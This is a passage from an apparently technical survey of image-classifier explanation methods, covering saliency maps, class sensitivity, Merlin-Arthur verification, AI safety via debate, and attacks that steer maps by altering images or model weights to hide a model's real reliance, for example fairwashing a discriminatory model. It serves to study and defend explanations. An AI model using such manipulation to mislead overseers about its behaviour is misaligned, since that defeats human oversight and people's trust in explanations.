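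One such method, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96.0 percent accuracy from a single pixel per image, compared with 97.8 percent for a classifier that saw every pixel. One pixel can't show the shape of a digit, but its position can encode the label. If the selector recognises a 7, for example, it picks the position that stands for "7", and the predictor learns which digit that position stands for. Jethani and colleagues prove that this is the best strategy under the training objective whenever the image determines the label, the image has at least as many pixels as there are classes, and the objective penalises every additional pixel.

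They propose to detect such codes with a separate classifier, EVAL-X, which learns from images with a random half of their pixels hidden. The positions of the hidden pixels are random, so they contain no information about the label and EVAL-X has no code to learn. Given the pixels that L2X selected, EVAL-X was 11.4 percent accurate, about the same as guessing among ten digits. REAL-X, their own explanation method, trains its predictor the same way as EVAL-X. Given the pixels that REAL-X selected, its own predictor was 93.8 percent accurate and EVAL-X 86.7 percent.

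In a dataset of chest X-rays where about half the patients had an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75 percent with its own predictor to 54 percent with EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the explanations from four methods for 50 of these X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the other three ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

*Hide&Seek* (2026), which introduces a newer method of this kind, attributes REAL-X's weaker predictions to its training on random halves, since the final explanations keep far fewer inputs. The same objection applies to EVAL-X. A random half of a digit image contains about 392 pixels, so an image with one visible pixel is unlike anything EVAL-X was trained on. This mismatch may explain part of the drop for L2X, although one pixel contains too little information for any classifier to identify a digit.

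Mask optimisation keeps the classifier fixed, so the classifier can't learn a new code together with the mask. But *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) reports that the choice of which inputs to mask can carry information even in ordinary saliency methods. It used small artificial datasets with logical rules, and the effect was most consistent when the label depended on an exclusive "or", which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

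### A helpful selector and a hostile one

Gupta and colleagues' soundness score covers only the masks that the tested method produces, so a method can score well by failing to find masks that support false labels. Interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a limited verifier, have a stricter standard. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) defines soundness as the requirement that no prover can make the verifier accept an invalid input with high probability.

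*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to image classification by adding an opponent. Merlin selects pixels to help a classifier called Arthur name the right class. Morgana selects pixels from the same image to make Arthur name a wrong one. Arthur is not told who selected the pixels, and may answer "Don't know!". Completeness is how often Arthur names the right class from Merlin's pixels, and soundness is how often Arthur avoids naming a wrong class from Morgana's.

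Suppose sea and sky appear equally often in pictures of boats and of islands. Merlin and Arthur could agree on a code in which Merlin shows the sea for a boat and the sky for an island. Morgana breaks the code by showing the sky from a boat picture, which leads Arthur to answer "island". Training against Morgana teaches Arthur to answer "Don't know!" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to show the boat.

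This setup gives a guarantee about Merlin's selections. Their precision, $\mathrm{Pr}$, is the probability that another image with the same selected pixels belongs to the same class. Let $\epsilon_c$ be the rate at which Merlin fails and $\epsilon_s$ the rate at which Morgana succeeds, each for the worse of two classes. With $q = \kappa\epsilon_s/\alpha$, the guarantee is

$$\mathrm{Pr} \ge 1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{q}{1 - \epsilon_c + q/B}$$

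$B$ is the ratio of the class sizes, $\alpha$ is Morgana's success rate relative to Merlin's on images that contain features Merlin uses, and $\kappa$ describes a quirk of the dataset. If Merlin fails in 5 percent of cases, Morgana succeeds in 1 percent, and the other quantities all equal 1, the precision is at least 94 percent. With $\kappa = 10$ the guarantee falls to 85 percent, and with $\kappa = 100$ to 44 percent, which is worse than guessing between two equal classes. If Morgana has a tenth of Merlin's strength ($\alpha = 0.1$), the guarantee weakens as much as it does with $\kappa = 10$. The guarantee therefore accounts for a poor search for false explanations by becoming weaker, whereas the FGVis percentages do not account for one.

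Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate $\kappa$ with a dataset in which it equals 6. One class has six pictures with a single fruit each and one picture with six fish. The other has six pictures with a single fish each and one with six fruits. If Merlin shows a fruit for the first class and a fish for the second, Arthur is right in six of seven cases, and Morgana can exploit only the seventh. Yet each individual fruit appears once in each class, so its precision is only 50 percent.

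Nobody can currently confirm that a real dataset has a small $\kappa$. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that $\kappa$ never exceeds the number of possible features in one image. For rectangles of a fixed size, this limit grows in proportion to the number of pixels $d$, but for arbitrary sets of pixels it is about $2^d$, which is too large to be useful for free pixel masks. They conjecture that Merlin would find it hard to exploit the quirks that make $\kappa$ large. In their tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the measured precision always exceeded the guarantee, which supports the assumption that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ are moderate, at least on this simple data.

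They also tested whether Merlin could hide a bias. They trained Arthur on census data to accept only men, let Merlin show one feature per person, and penalised Merlin for showing "sex". When Morgana had no influence on the training, Merlin switched to a code, showing education for men and working hours for women. When they required a soundness of at least 90 percent, Merlin showed "sex" despite the penalty, which made the discrimination visible. Under a heavier penalty, Merlin hid "sex", but accuracy fell to 45 percent and the discrimination disappeared.

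The guarantee covers only Arthur, a classifier trained on partial images, and does not extend to an existing network that someone wants to explain. Training Arthur on ordinary photographs has also proved difficult. In a successor study, *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025), the pixel version reached a completeness of only 35.1 percent on ImageNet. Its soundness was 99.7 percent, but a classifier that answered "Don't know!" to everything would be perfectly sound.

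Turan and colleagues therefore let Merlin and Morgana choose from a vocabulary of concepts instead of pixels. For photographs, CLIP gives each concept's name a score, and each selector passes on 32 of these scores. On ImageNet, completeness rose to 67.0 percent with a soundness of 99.9 percent, while an ordinary ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 76.0 percent. On CIFAR-100, completeness rose from 15.3 to 83.3 percent. With CLIP, the explanation is a list of words, so it no longer marks where the evidence is, and it can reflect CLIP's mistakes. The soundness figure holds only against the Morgana they trained. They acknowledge that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ cannot in general be estimated from data, and they treat the guarantee as motivation, not as a measured result.

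### Letting the other side reply

Merlin gets no chance to respond to Morgana. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue in front of a human who could not answer the question unaided, on the hypothesis that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. The paper tested the idea on handwritten digits, with a neural network as the judge. Both sides chose pixels from the same image, and the judge saw all the pixels they chose. Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, bases an argument for trusting an AI research agent on a similar premise, that good performance in debate implies mostly honest behaviour.

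Irving and colleagues first trained the judge to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels, which belong to the pen strokes, and then kept it fixed. In each game, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both announced their digits in advance and took turns revealing real pixels until they had revealed four or six in total. The player whose digit the judge scored higher won. A search program chose the moves, and an image counted as a success only if the honest player could beat all nine false digits.

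| Pixels shown | Judge with random pixels | Debate, lie fixed in advance | Debate, lie free to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The large gains in the middle column are partly due to an easier task, because the judge compared only two digits instead of ten, although the liar had nine attempts per image. In the last column, the judge chose among all ten digits and any mistake counted as a win for the liar, so the task was the same as with random pixels. Debate still helped, by 11.5 and 15 percentage points. Fixing the lie in advance matters because a liar who can switch digits can adapt to the pixels already visible.

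The toy classifier shows why allowing an opponent to reply protects against selective evidence. Its limousine mask worked by keeping all three negative pixels and hiding the positive ones. If the two sides take turns choosing pixels, the lizard side answers every −1 with a +2, and "lizard" wins after any equal number of turns. An optimiser that builds a mask for an absent class has no opponent to reveal the pixels it hides.

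The lies that still succeeded mostly involved the digits 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because players could reveal only nonzero pixels. The strokes of a 5 fit an 8 fairly well. The best evidence against the 8 is the dark gap where its remaining stroke should be, but the honest player was not allowed to show it.

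## Maps that hardly change when the class is changed

A visual explanation can mislead people about an absent class even when no optimiser has created any evidence. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a dog beside two maps, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same. Someone who saw only the second might take it as evidence for a flute, but the method marks the dog for either class.

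The mask searches described earlier produce a different kind of false explanation. When a mask creates a limousine, the classifier does label the masked picture "limousine". If we kept only the pixels that the flute map marks, the classifier would presumably still label the picture as a dog. Running the classifier on only the marked pixels can therefore show that such a map is false, even though it looks fine.

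Rudin objects to the common practice of demonstrating a method only with maps for the correct class. A map that highlights the dog looks right for "husky", but readers who see only that map can't tell that the map for "flute" is the same. The maps could be identical for every class even if the classifier were always wrong. Because one photograph can't show how common the problem is, researchers measure class sensitivity, the degree to which a map changes when the target class changes on the same image.

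### Comparing the two most likely classes

*CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) proposes a simple test that compares each photograph's maps for the two classes that the network rates most likely. The test takes the 5 percent of pixels with the highest values in each map and measures what share the two sets have in common. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each set contains about 2,500 pixels, so 2,000 shared pixels would be an overlap of 80 percent. Two random sets would overlap by about 5 percent.

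A method passes if its median overlap is significantly below 50 percent. Williamson and colleagues check this with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks photographs by how far their overlap is from 50 percent and tests whether those below outweigh those above. They call the threshold lenient. A method with a median overlap of 45 percent, nine times the overlap expected by chance, could still pass.

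They tested Grad-CAM, four of its variants and their own method, CASE, on four convolutional networks. For each network they sampled 1,000 validation photographs from ImageNet and from CIFAR-100, and kept those that the network classified correctly. These are the ImageNet results:

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fails | passes | fails | fails |
| Grad-CAM++ | passes | passes | fails | passes |
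| Ablation-CAM | fails | passes | fails | fails |
| LayerCAM | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Score-CAM | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| CASE | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The five existing methods passed in 10 of 20 cases. Nearly all their failures had a p-value of 1, which means they failed because most overlaps were above 50 percent, not because there were too few photographs.

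Half of the ten passes came from DenseNet, and these depended on the layer used to make the maps. Williamson and colleagues first used DenseNet's last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 filters were active for a typical class, compared with several hundred in the other networks. When they used the normalisation layer just before the classifier, only CASE and Score-CAM passed. They conclude that the convolutional layer has unusually selective filters. However, that layer adds only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the classifier, so its maps leave out most of what determines the score.

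Blank maps can also help a method pass the test. Some of the Score-CAM maps that Williamson and colleagues show for ResNet are blank, yet Score-CAM passed on ResNet. The "top 5 percent" of a blank map is an arbitrary set of pixels, which may overlap very little with the marks in another map. A blank map may be the right answer for an absent class, but overlap doesn't measure whether it is.

### When similar maps are correct

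The second most likely class is often similar to the first, and the network may recognise both by the same features. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two blue birds, the blue grosbeak and the grandala, which differ mainly in the colour of their wings. For a photograph of a grosbeak, the maps for the two species are nearly identical and cover the body.

When the map comes from the last layer before a linear classifier, Grad-CAM weights each filter in proportion to the classifier's own weight for it. If the classifier has similar weights for two species, their maps must be similar too. The blue body raises both species' scores, so both maps are faithful when they mark it.

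The overlap test would still count these two maps as a failure. Williamson and colleagues expect maps for "airplane" and "barbell" to differ more than maps for "terrier" and "poodle", but their test uses the same threshold for every pair. A high overlap on the top two classes therefore shows that a method can't help a user choose between them, but not that either map is wrong.

### Subtracting what rival classes share

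CASE tries to separate such classes by removing the evidence they share. For a target class $u$, it first finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with $u$ on a set of held-out photographs. It then computes the gradient of each class's score with respect to the last layer's responses. If $\gamma_u$ is the gradient for the target and $\bar\gamma$ the average gradient for the three rivals, CASE uses

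$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\langle \gamma_u, \bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2 + \epsilon}\,\bar\gamma$$

where $\langle \gamma_u, \bar\gamma\rangle$ measures how far the two gradients point the same way, and the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The subtraction removes the part of $\gamma_u$ that lies along $\bar\gamma$. CASE multiplies the remainder by the layer's responses and sets negative totals to zero, as Grad-CAM does.

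Suppose a layer has only two filters, one for grey fur and one for blue eyes. The gradient is (3, 1) for "husky" and (3, 0) for "malamute", a similar breed. If "malamute" is the only rival, the formula changes the husky's gradient to (0, 1), so the map marks only the blue eyes. If "husky" is the only rival, the malamute's gradient becomes (0.3, −0.9), so blue eyes count against "malamute".

The example also shows why CASE does so well on the overlap test. The formula turned two nearly parallel gradients, with a cosine of 0.95, into nearly opposite ones, with a cosine of −0.95. It reverses the sign of the cosine whenever two classes are each other's only rival. Averaging over three rivals weakens the effect, but the second most likely class will often be among the classes that the network confuses with the first. The low overlap therefore comes partly from the formula itself, and we need other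 evidence that the separated maps are faithful.

Williamson and colleagues provide some. They removed the marked 5 percent of pixels and measured how far the probability of the correct class fell:

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | 0.205 | 0.116 | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.192 | 0.113 | 0.136 | 0.133 |
| LayerCAM | 0.169 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.154 |
| Score-CAM | 0.206 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.147 |

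CASE was significantly better than LayerCAM on ConvNeXt and significantly worse than LayerCAM and Score-CAM on VGG. The other differences in this table could be due to chance. By this measure, CASE's maps for the correct class are about as faithful as the other methods' maps. But the experiment did not test maps for the second class, which make up half of every comparison in the overlap test.

Finer-CAM uses a simpler subtraction. It replaces the target's score $y^c$ with $y^c - \gamma y^d$, where $y^d$ is the score of a similar class and $\gamma$ is adjustable (0.6 by default). Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives ordinary Grad-CAM, and higher values concentrate the map on distinguishing details. Zhang and colleagues hid the top 5 percent of pixels and measured how much more the target's probability fell than the similar class's. On a dataset of 525 bird species, this difference was 0.174 with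 Grad-CAM and 0.192 with Finer-CAM, a modest improvement.

Neither formula guarantees an empty map for an absent class. If a user applies CASE to "limousine" in the lizard photograph, it compares limousines with the classes the network confuses with them, probably other vehicles such as minivans. CASE then removes what limousines share with those vehicles, but not what they share with the lizard. With Finer-CAM, the user could select "lizard" as the comparison, but the map would then answer "Why limousine rather than lizard?" Elisha and colleagues warn that people may misread a map if they don't know which question it answers.

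### Comparing a present class with an absent one

Testing with an absent class avoids the problem of similar classes, because a husky and a flute should share little evidence. Two studies compared the maps for the most likely and least likely classes. *There and Back Again* (2020) computed the correlation between the two maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using the network VGG16, and treated a value near zero as ideal. Grad-CAM's correlation was negative. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) ran a similar test on two datasets and two networks. The maps made by Grad-CAM, RISE and covering patches of the image all had correlations near or below zero, while guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, did worst.

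Grad-CAM therefore often fails to separate the top two classes but does separate the most likely class from the least likely one. This supports the explanation that similar classes share evidence. However, a negative correlation means only that the map for the absent class tends to be strong where the map for the dog is weak, for example in the background, not that the map is empty. Correlation also ignores a map's overall strength, so a nearly blank map and a vivid one can get the same value.

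In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen one. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the random class is almost always absent from the image. They measured the structural similarity of the two maps, which is 1 for identical pictures, on 200 photographs. One group of methods scored very close to 1, while the others, including plain gradients, scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

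The methods in the first group, such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and guided backpropagation, all use modified backpropagation. They pass the target class's score back through the network layer by layer as "relevance", using special rules in place of the ordinary gradient. One version of LRP produced practically indistinguishable maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture.

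### Why the class disappears on the way back

Sixt and colleagues trace the problem in several of these methods to a rule that passes back only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. Suppose every layer has two neurons and the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

One class starts with relevance (1, 0) and another with (0, 1). After one layer, the values are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). After three layers they are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), and after five they agree to three decimal places. Each layer mixes the relevance further, until the result hardly depends on the starting class.

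Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, $C = c\,\gamma^T$. For any starting vector $v$,

$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^T v)$$

which is always the same map $c$ multiplied by a single number. Since programs rescale maps before displaying them, even that number disappears. In simulations, the convergence was exponentially fast. Ordinary gradients escape it because negative weights let contributions cancel, and Grad-CAM escapes it because it uses ordinary gradients.

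Contrastive LRP tries to solve this problem by subtracting a map for all the other classes from the target's map, but when the two maps are almost the same, only a tiny difference remains. Another remedy introduces negative values only in the last layer. This increases class sensitivity, but Sixt and colleagues argue that the maps would converge again if the network had more fully connected layers. DeepLIFT was the only modified method that passed their tests, and it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other throughout the network.

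They also suggest why researchers overlooked the fault for so long. Nobody knows the true explanation, so it is easy to blame the network for a strange map. Standard datasets also mostly show one object per photograph, so a map that always marks the main object looks right. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a more favourable reading, that these maps represent the input information used in the decision rather than a score for each input. Even on that reading, a map that is the same for "husky" and "flute" can't explain why the network prefers one of them.

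### A green square that is not there

Most of these tests used convolutional networks, and their results may not apply to newer models. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) scored thirteen methods on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks do not fully carry over to vision transformers.

CLIP scores how well a caption matches an image, so users can ask about anything that words can describe. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni, 2025) applied Grad-CAM to a vision-transformer version of CLIP, using a picture of coloured shapes. For the caption "a green circle", Grad-CAM marked the green circle. For "a green square", which was not in the picture, it marked both the red square and the green circle.

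This map changed when the caption changed, so it is sensitive to the caption. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues think it reveals a fault in CLIP itself, which detects "green" and "square" separately but not whether they belong to the same object. If so, the map is faithful, like the map for "cow" on the black sheep. The researchers also found neurons that respond to several shapes and colours at once. Pairs of features that shared more neurons were harder to tell apart in CLIP's output, but the researchers describe this correlation as weak.

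The green square is a single example judged by eye. The map's strength before rescaling also matters here. If CLIP gave "a green square" a much lower score than "a red square", it may have detected the mismatch even though the map looks full. The location of the marks is also uncertain, because information about an object can spread to other parts of the image in CLIP, as in other vision transformers.

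### How people judge the maps

A map that marks the main object for every class will look plausible even when the predicted class is wrong. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) examined whether people can use visual explanations to recognise wrong predictions, running 19 studies with 50 online workers each. In one task, participants saw a photograph and an explanation, but not the name of the predicted class, and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM on photographs of birds, participants accepted 72.4 percent of the correct predictions and 67.2 percent of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, they accepted 70.8 and 55.2 percent.

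This study shows that people often believed wrong predictions accompanied by maps. It does not show that the maps increased their trust, because it had no comparison group without explanations. Participants who saw neither a class name nor a map would have had nothing to judge. Williamson and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as evidence that explanations can increase trust in a model that is wrong.

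In another task, participants saw maps for four classes side by side and chose the one for the correct class. This is close to what Rudin recommends because it shows maps for more than one label. Participants chose the right map 71.2 percent of the time when the network had classified the bird correctly, but only 26.4 percent of the time, about the same as guessing, when it had not. On ImageNet, the figures were 51.2 and 30.0 percent. The participants were not bird experts, who might have done better. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticises HIVE for asking people to give fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, but its objections mainly concern methods that compare an image with stored examples.

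Rudin's solution is to use models that are interpretable by design. Kim and colleagues tested one such model, BagNet, which computes a map for every class and predicts the class whose map has the highest total. Participants saw four maps and had to identify the predicted class, so they only needed to pick the map with the strongest colours. On photographs of birds, they succeeded 50.4 percent of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0 percent when it was wrong. The maps apparently looked too similar for them to tell apart, although adding up the values in each map would always have identified the predicted class.

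## Steering a map by altering the image or the model

A mask can draw a limousine on a lizard, or a map for "transverse flute" can mark a dog, without anyone intending it. People can also steer a map on purpose, without changing the explanation method. They use an optimiser to change the photograph or the classifier's weights until the method produces the map they want.

| What the optimiser changes | What stays fixed | What the viewer wrongly believes |
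|---|---|---|
| The mask | The photograph and the classifier | The photograph contains evidence for an absent class |
| The photograph, very slightly | The classifier, the explanation method and (nearly) the class probabilities | The classifier relied on a region that someone else chose |
| The classifier's weights | The photographs, the explanation method and (nearly) the predictions | The classifier generally relies on regions that someone else chose |

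In the last two cases the target class is usually the predicted class, and the prediction may well be correct even though the marks are false. Testing the method with absent classes on unaltered photographs and an unaltered model would not reveal the problem.

### The same label with a different map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou reported the earlier finding in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017). They looked for imperceptible changes to a photograph that alter the map but not the predicted label. One motive was medical. If a doctor uses a map to decide where to biopsy, a false map can do harm even when the diagnosis is right.

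"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs with three kinds of map: plain gradients, DeepLIFT, and integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a line from a reference image to the photograph. Altering one photograph of a trailer truck moved the map's strongest marks from the truck to a cloud above it, and the network still predicted "trailer truck". Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three to manipulate.

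Even random noise changed which pixels ranked highest. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every colour value by eight levels out of 255, on average fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. But the overall shape of the maps changed little, so the noise mostly reshuffled pixels within the same regions. Their deliberate changes were far more effective and could move the highlighted area to another part of the picture.

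Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made a photograph produce a map chosen in advance. If $h(x)$ is the map for photograph $x$, $g(x)$ the classifier's output and $h^t$ the chosen map, the altered photograph $x'$ should minimise

$$\lVert h(x') - h^t \rVert^2 + \gamma\, \lVert g(x') - g(x) \rVert^2$$

The first term makes the map more like the chosen one, the second penalises any change in the output, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. The altered photograph must also look like the original, which was checked afterwards by comparing the two.

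In one demonstration, the chosen map was a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated". In another, a photograph of a dog produced the map of a cat. The tests on the network VGG-16 included 100 trials for each of six explanation methods. The predicted class never changed, and the output typically changed by only about a thousandth. Tests on three other convolutional networks gave comparable results.

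Altering the image or the model can produce a cat-shaped map for a dog photograph, and the map still serves as the explanation for the prediction "dog". The adversarial evidence that a mask creates may look similar, but this kind of alteration hardly changes the cat score. Someone who compared only the class probabilities before and after would therefore not notice that the map had been altered.

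### How a gradient can turn while the score stands still

This manipulation doesn't work on a linear classifier, at least for plain gradient maps, because the gradient is the same for every photograph. It also fails on a single nonlinear neuron. If the score is $q(w^T x)$ for some curve $q$, changing the photograph can change the gradient's length, but the gradient always points along $w$, so the map looks the same after rescaling.

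Two pixels and one ReLU step are enough if the score also contains a second, linear term. Suppose the score is

$$S = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

which equals the larger of the two pixel values. At the picture (1.01, 1.00) the score is 1.01 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the map marks only the first pixel. At (1.00, 1.01) the score is again 1.01, but the gradient is (0, 1), and the map marks only the second. Each pixel has moved by 0.01 and the score hasn't moved at all.

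On paper, the pictures with a score of 1.01 form a line with a right-angled corner. The gradient is perpendicular to this line, so it turns by 90 degrees as the picture passes the corner. In a real network, the images with a given score form a surface in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and every ReLU neuron can put creases in it. An optimiser can search many directions for a crease that turns the gradient the desired way. Ghorbani and colleagues found the small CIFAR-10 images harder to manipulate than ImageNet images, which fits this account, although they also used a different network.

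Dombrowski and colleagues turned the argument into a bound on how far a map can change. They replaced ReLU with softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, which has a rounded bend in place of the corner. A large $\beta$ makes the bend sharp and a small one makes it gentle. For two images $p$ and $p_0$ that are close together and have the same score, and with the gradient scaled to length one,

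$$\lVert h(p) - h(p_0) \rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p,p_0) \;\le\; \beta C\, d(p,p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood, $d$ is the distance between the images along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. In the two-pixel example, the curvature is at most about $0.71\beta$ and the distance is about 0.014, so the bound is roughly $0.01\beta$. The gradients themselves behave as follows:

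| Version | Gradient at (1.01, 1.00) | Gradient at (1.00, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) |

The theorem shows that lowering $\beta$ lowers the limit on manipulation, but it doesn't show that the limit is low for a real network. $C$ involves products of the weights' sizes across layers and may be very large. The distance along a folded surface can also be much greater than the straight-line distance, so two pictures that look identical may be far apart along it.

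### Smoothing the map

The remedy follows from the bound. Dombrowski and colleagues keep the original network for predictions but compute the map from a copy that replaces every ReLU with a softplus whose $\beta$ is small, around 1. Lowering $\beta$ restored the manipulated photographs' original maps for all six methods.

An attacker who knows about the smoothing can try to manipulate the smoothed map. Dombrowski and colleagues also tested this, and the resulting maps resembled the chosen ones much less closely than before, even though the changes to the photographs were about as large or larger. SmoothGrad, an older technique that averages the maps of many noisy copies of a photograph, gave similar protection but needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, while softplus needs one. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a network with a single layer, averaging over a suitable kind of noise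 is the same as smoothing with softplus.

Whether the smoothed map or the real gradient is more faithful depends on the size of the changes the user cares about. The smoothed map is open to the objection that it describes a network nobody uses for predictions. At (1.01, 1.00) the real score depends only on the first pixel, yet the smoothed map gives both pixels almost equal credit. But the real gradient is valid only for changes smaller than 0.01. If the first pixel went completely dark, the second would keep the score at 1.00, so a user may learn more about what supports the score from the smoothed map.

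### Stable maps and faithful maps

Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) used the same attack in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, applying Dombrowski and colleagues' objective to 100 pairs of ImageNet photographs and the network VGG16. They changed each colour value by at most eight levels. They compared six explanation methods: plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the pixel values, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, LRP, and their own method, Sharing Ratio Decomposition (SRD).

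SRD uses the network's activations. It treats all the filter responses at one location as a single vector and calculates what share of that vector came from each location in the previous layer, repeating this back to the pixels. A small change to a photograph usually changes activations only slightly, even when it sharply changes the direction of a gradient, which may be why SRD resists the attack. Its maps stayed the most similar to their originals on both measures used. After the attack on a photograph of a goldfish, SRD's map still marked the fish, but the other methods' maps did not.

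However, Kim and colleagues switched off SRD's class weighting for this test to isolate the effect of the decomposition, so the version they tested produces the same map whatever the target class. Users who want a map for a particular class need the weighting, and how well the weighted version resists attack is unknown. The comparison also left out smoothed maps, so it doesn't show whether SRD is better than smoothing, the existing remedy.

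Another experiment in the same study shows why stability is an incomplete goal. It used random noise in place of a deliberate attack, on 752 photographs, and also scored each method's fidelity to the network. These are some of the results for VGG16:

| Method | Instability under noise (lower is better) | Fidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.181 | 0.093 |
| LRP | 0.182 | 0.098 |
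| Guided backpropagation | 0.100 | 0.022 |
| SRD at full resolution | 0.099 | 0.069 |

Guided backpropagation was almost as stable as SRD, but it had the lowest fidelity of the four, and its maps hardly depend on the class. The full-resolution version of SRD also had lower fidelity than plain gradients, though a coarser version scored 0.206. A map that never changes is perfectly stable but explains nothing, so researchers need to test faithfulness as well as resistance to manipulation.

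### Moving the maps of CLIP

Sarpong and Commey consider it well documented that manipulation can produce arbitrary maps while barely changing the prediction. Most of that evidence comes from ordinary image classifiers, but Babadi and Karimipour (2026) studied CLIP in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*.

CLIP's prediction comes from a summary of the whole image, while the map in this study compares each patch's representation with that of a text. It is therefore easier to change one without the other than it is with a class score and its gradient. In one example, researchers altered a photograph of a bench so that CLIP still predicted "bench" but the map's strongest marks moved to the background.

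They measured the shift by comparing the highest-scoring patches before and after, and divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in either. With sets of equal size, this overlap can be converted into the approximate share of top patches that stayed in place. The ranges cover three versions of CLIP:

| Photographs | Overlap | Top patches that stayed |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.45–0.55 | 62–71% |
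| MS-COCO | 0.56–0.61 | 71–76% |
| Flickr30k | 0.73–0.87 | 84–93% |

Roughly a third of the top patches changed on ImageNet and about a tenth on Flickr30k, much less than Babadi and Karimipour's conclusion that people can manipulate CLIP's explanations arbitrarily would suggest. Comparing these changes with those caused by random noise of the same strength would help to interpret them, because random noise greatly disturbed the pixel rankings in the work of Ghorbani and colleagues.

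A small change in class probability is weak evidence that the predicted label stayed the same. In these tests, no class probability changed by more than about 0.004 on average. But in two examples that Babadi and Karimipour used for comparison, ordinary attacks on the prediction changed the label while shifting probabilities by only 0.0014 to 0.0061. Their own method preserved the label in both examples.

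Changes made for one version of CLIP also affected the maps from other versions, but less. In a separate test, the overlap was 0.44 to 0.58 on the version that the researchers had optimised against and 0.59 to 0.86 on the others. Drawing a map with a second version may therefore expose some manipulation, though two versions could equally produce different maps without any manipulation.

### Training a model to mislead

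Someone who controls the model can steer the maps for every photograph at once. A company might do this to make a discriminatory model look fair, which is known as fairwashing. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) explains mathematically why this is possible. Natural photographs occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. A model's predictions on that surface don't determine how its score changes in directions that leave the surface, and the gradient includes those directions.

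Suppose again that an image has two pixels, and that both have the same value in every natural photograph. A model whose score is $x_1$ and a model whose score is $x_2$ then make identical predictions on natural photographs, but their gradient maps mark different pixels. A third model with the score $10x_1 - 9x_2$ also makes the same predictions on these photographs, and so has the same accuracy, but its map shows strong evidence against the class at the second pixel.

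*DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) examines a further weakness of activation maps such as Grad-CAM. Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so a network can add the same quantity to every score without changing any probability. Grad-CAM, however, uses the gradient of a single score. If the added quantity measures the brightness at the image's border, Grad-CAM may mark the border as evidence for every class.

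Their remedy replaces the target class's score $y^c$ with its lead over the average of the others:

$$\Delta^c = y^c - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \ne c} y^j$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. Anything that all the scores share cancels out. On ordinary networks, the new maps were almost identical to Grad-CAM's, with a mean squared difference below 0.001, so a user loses little by switching.

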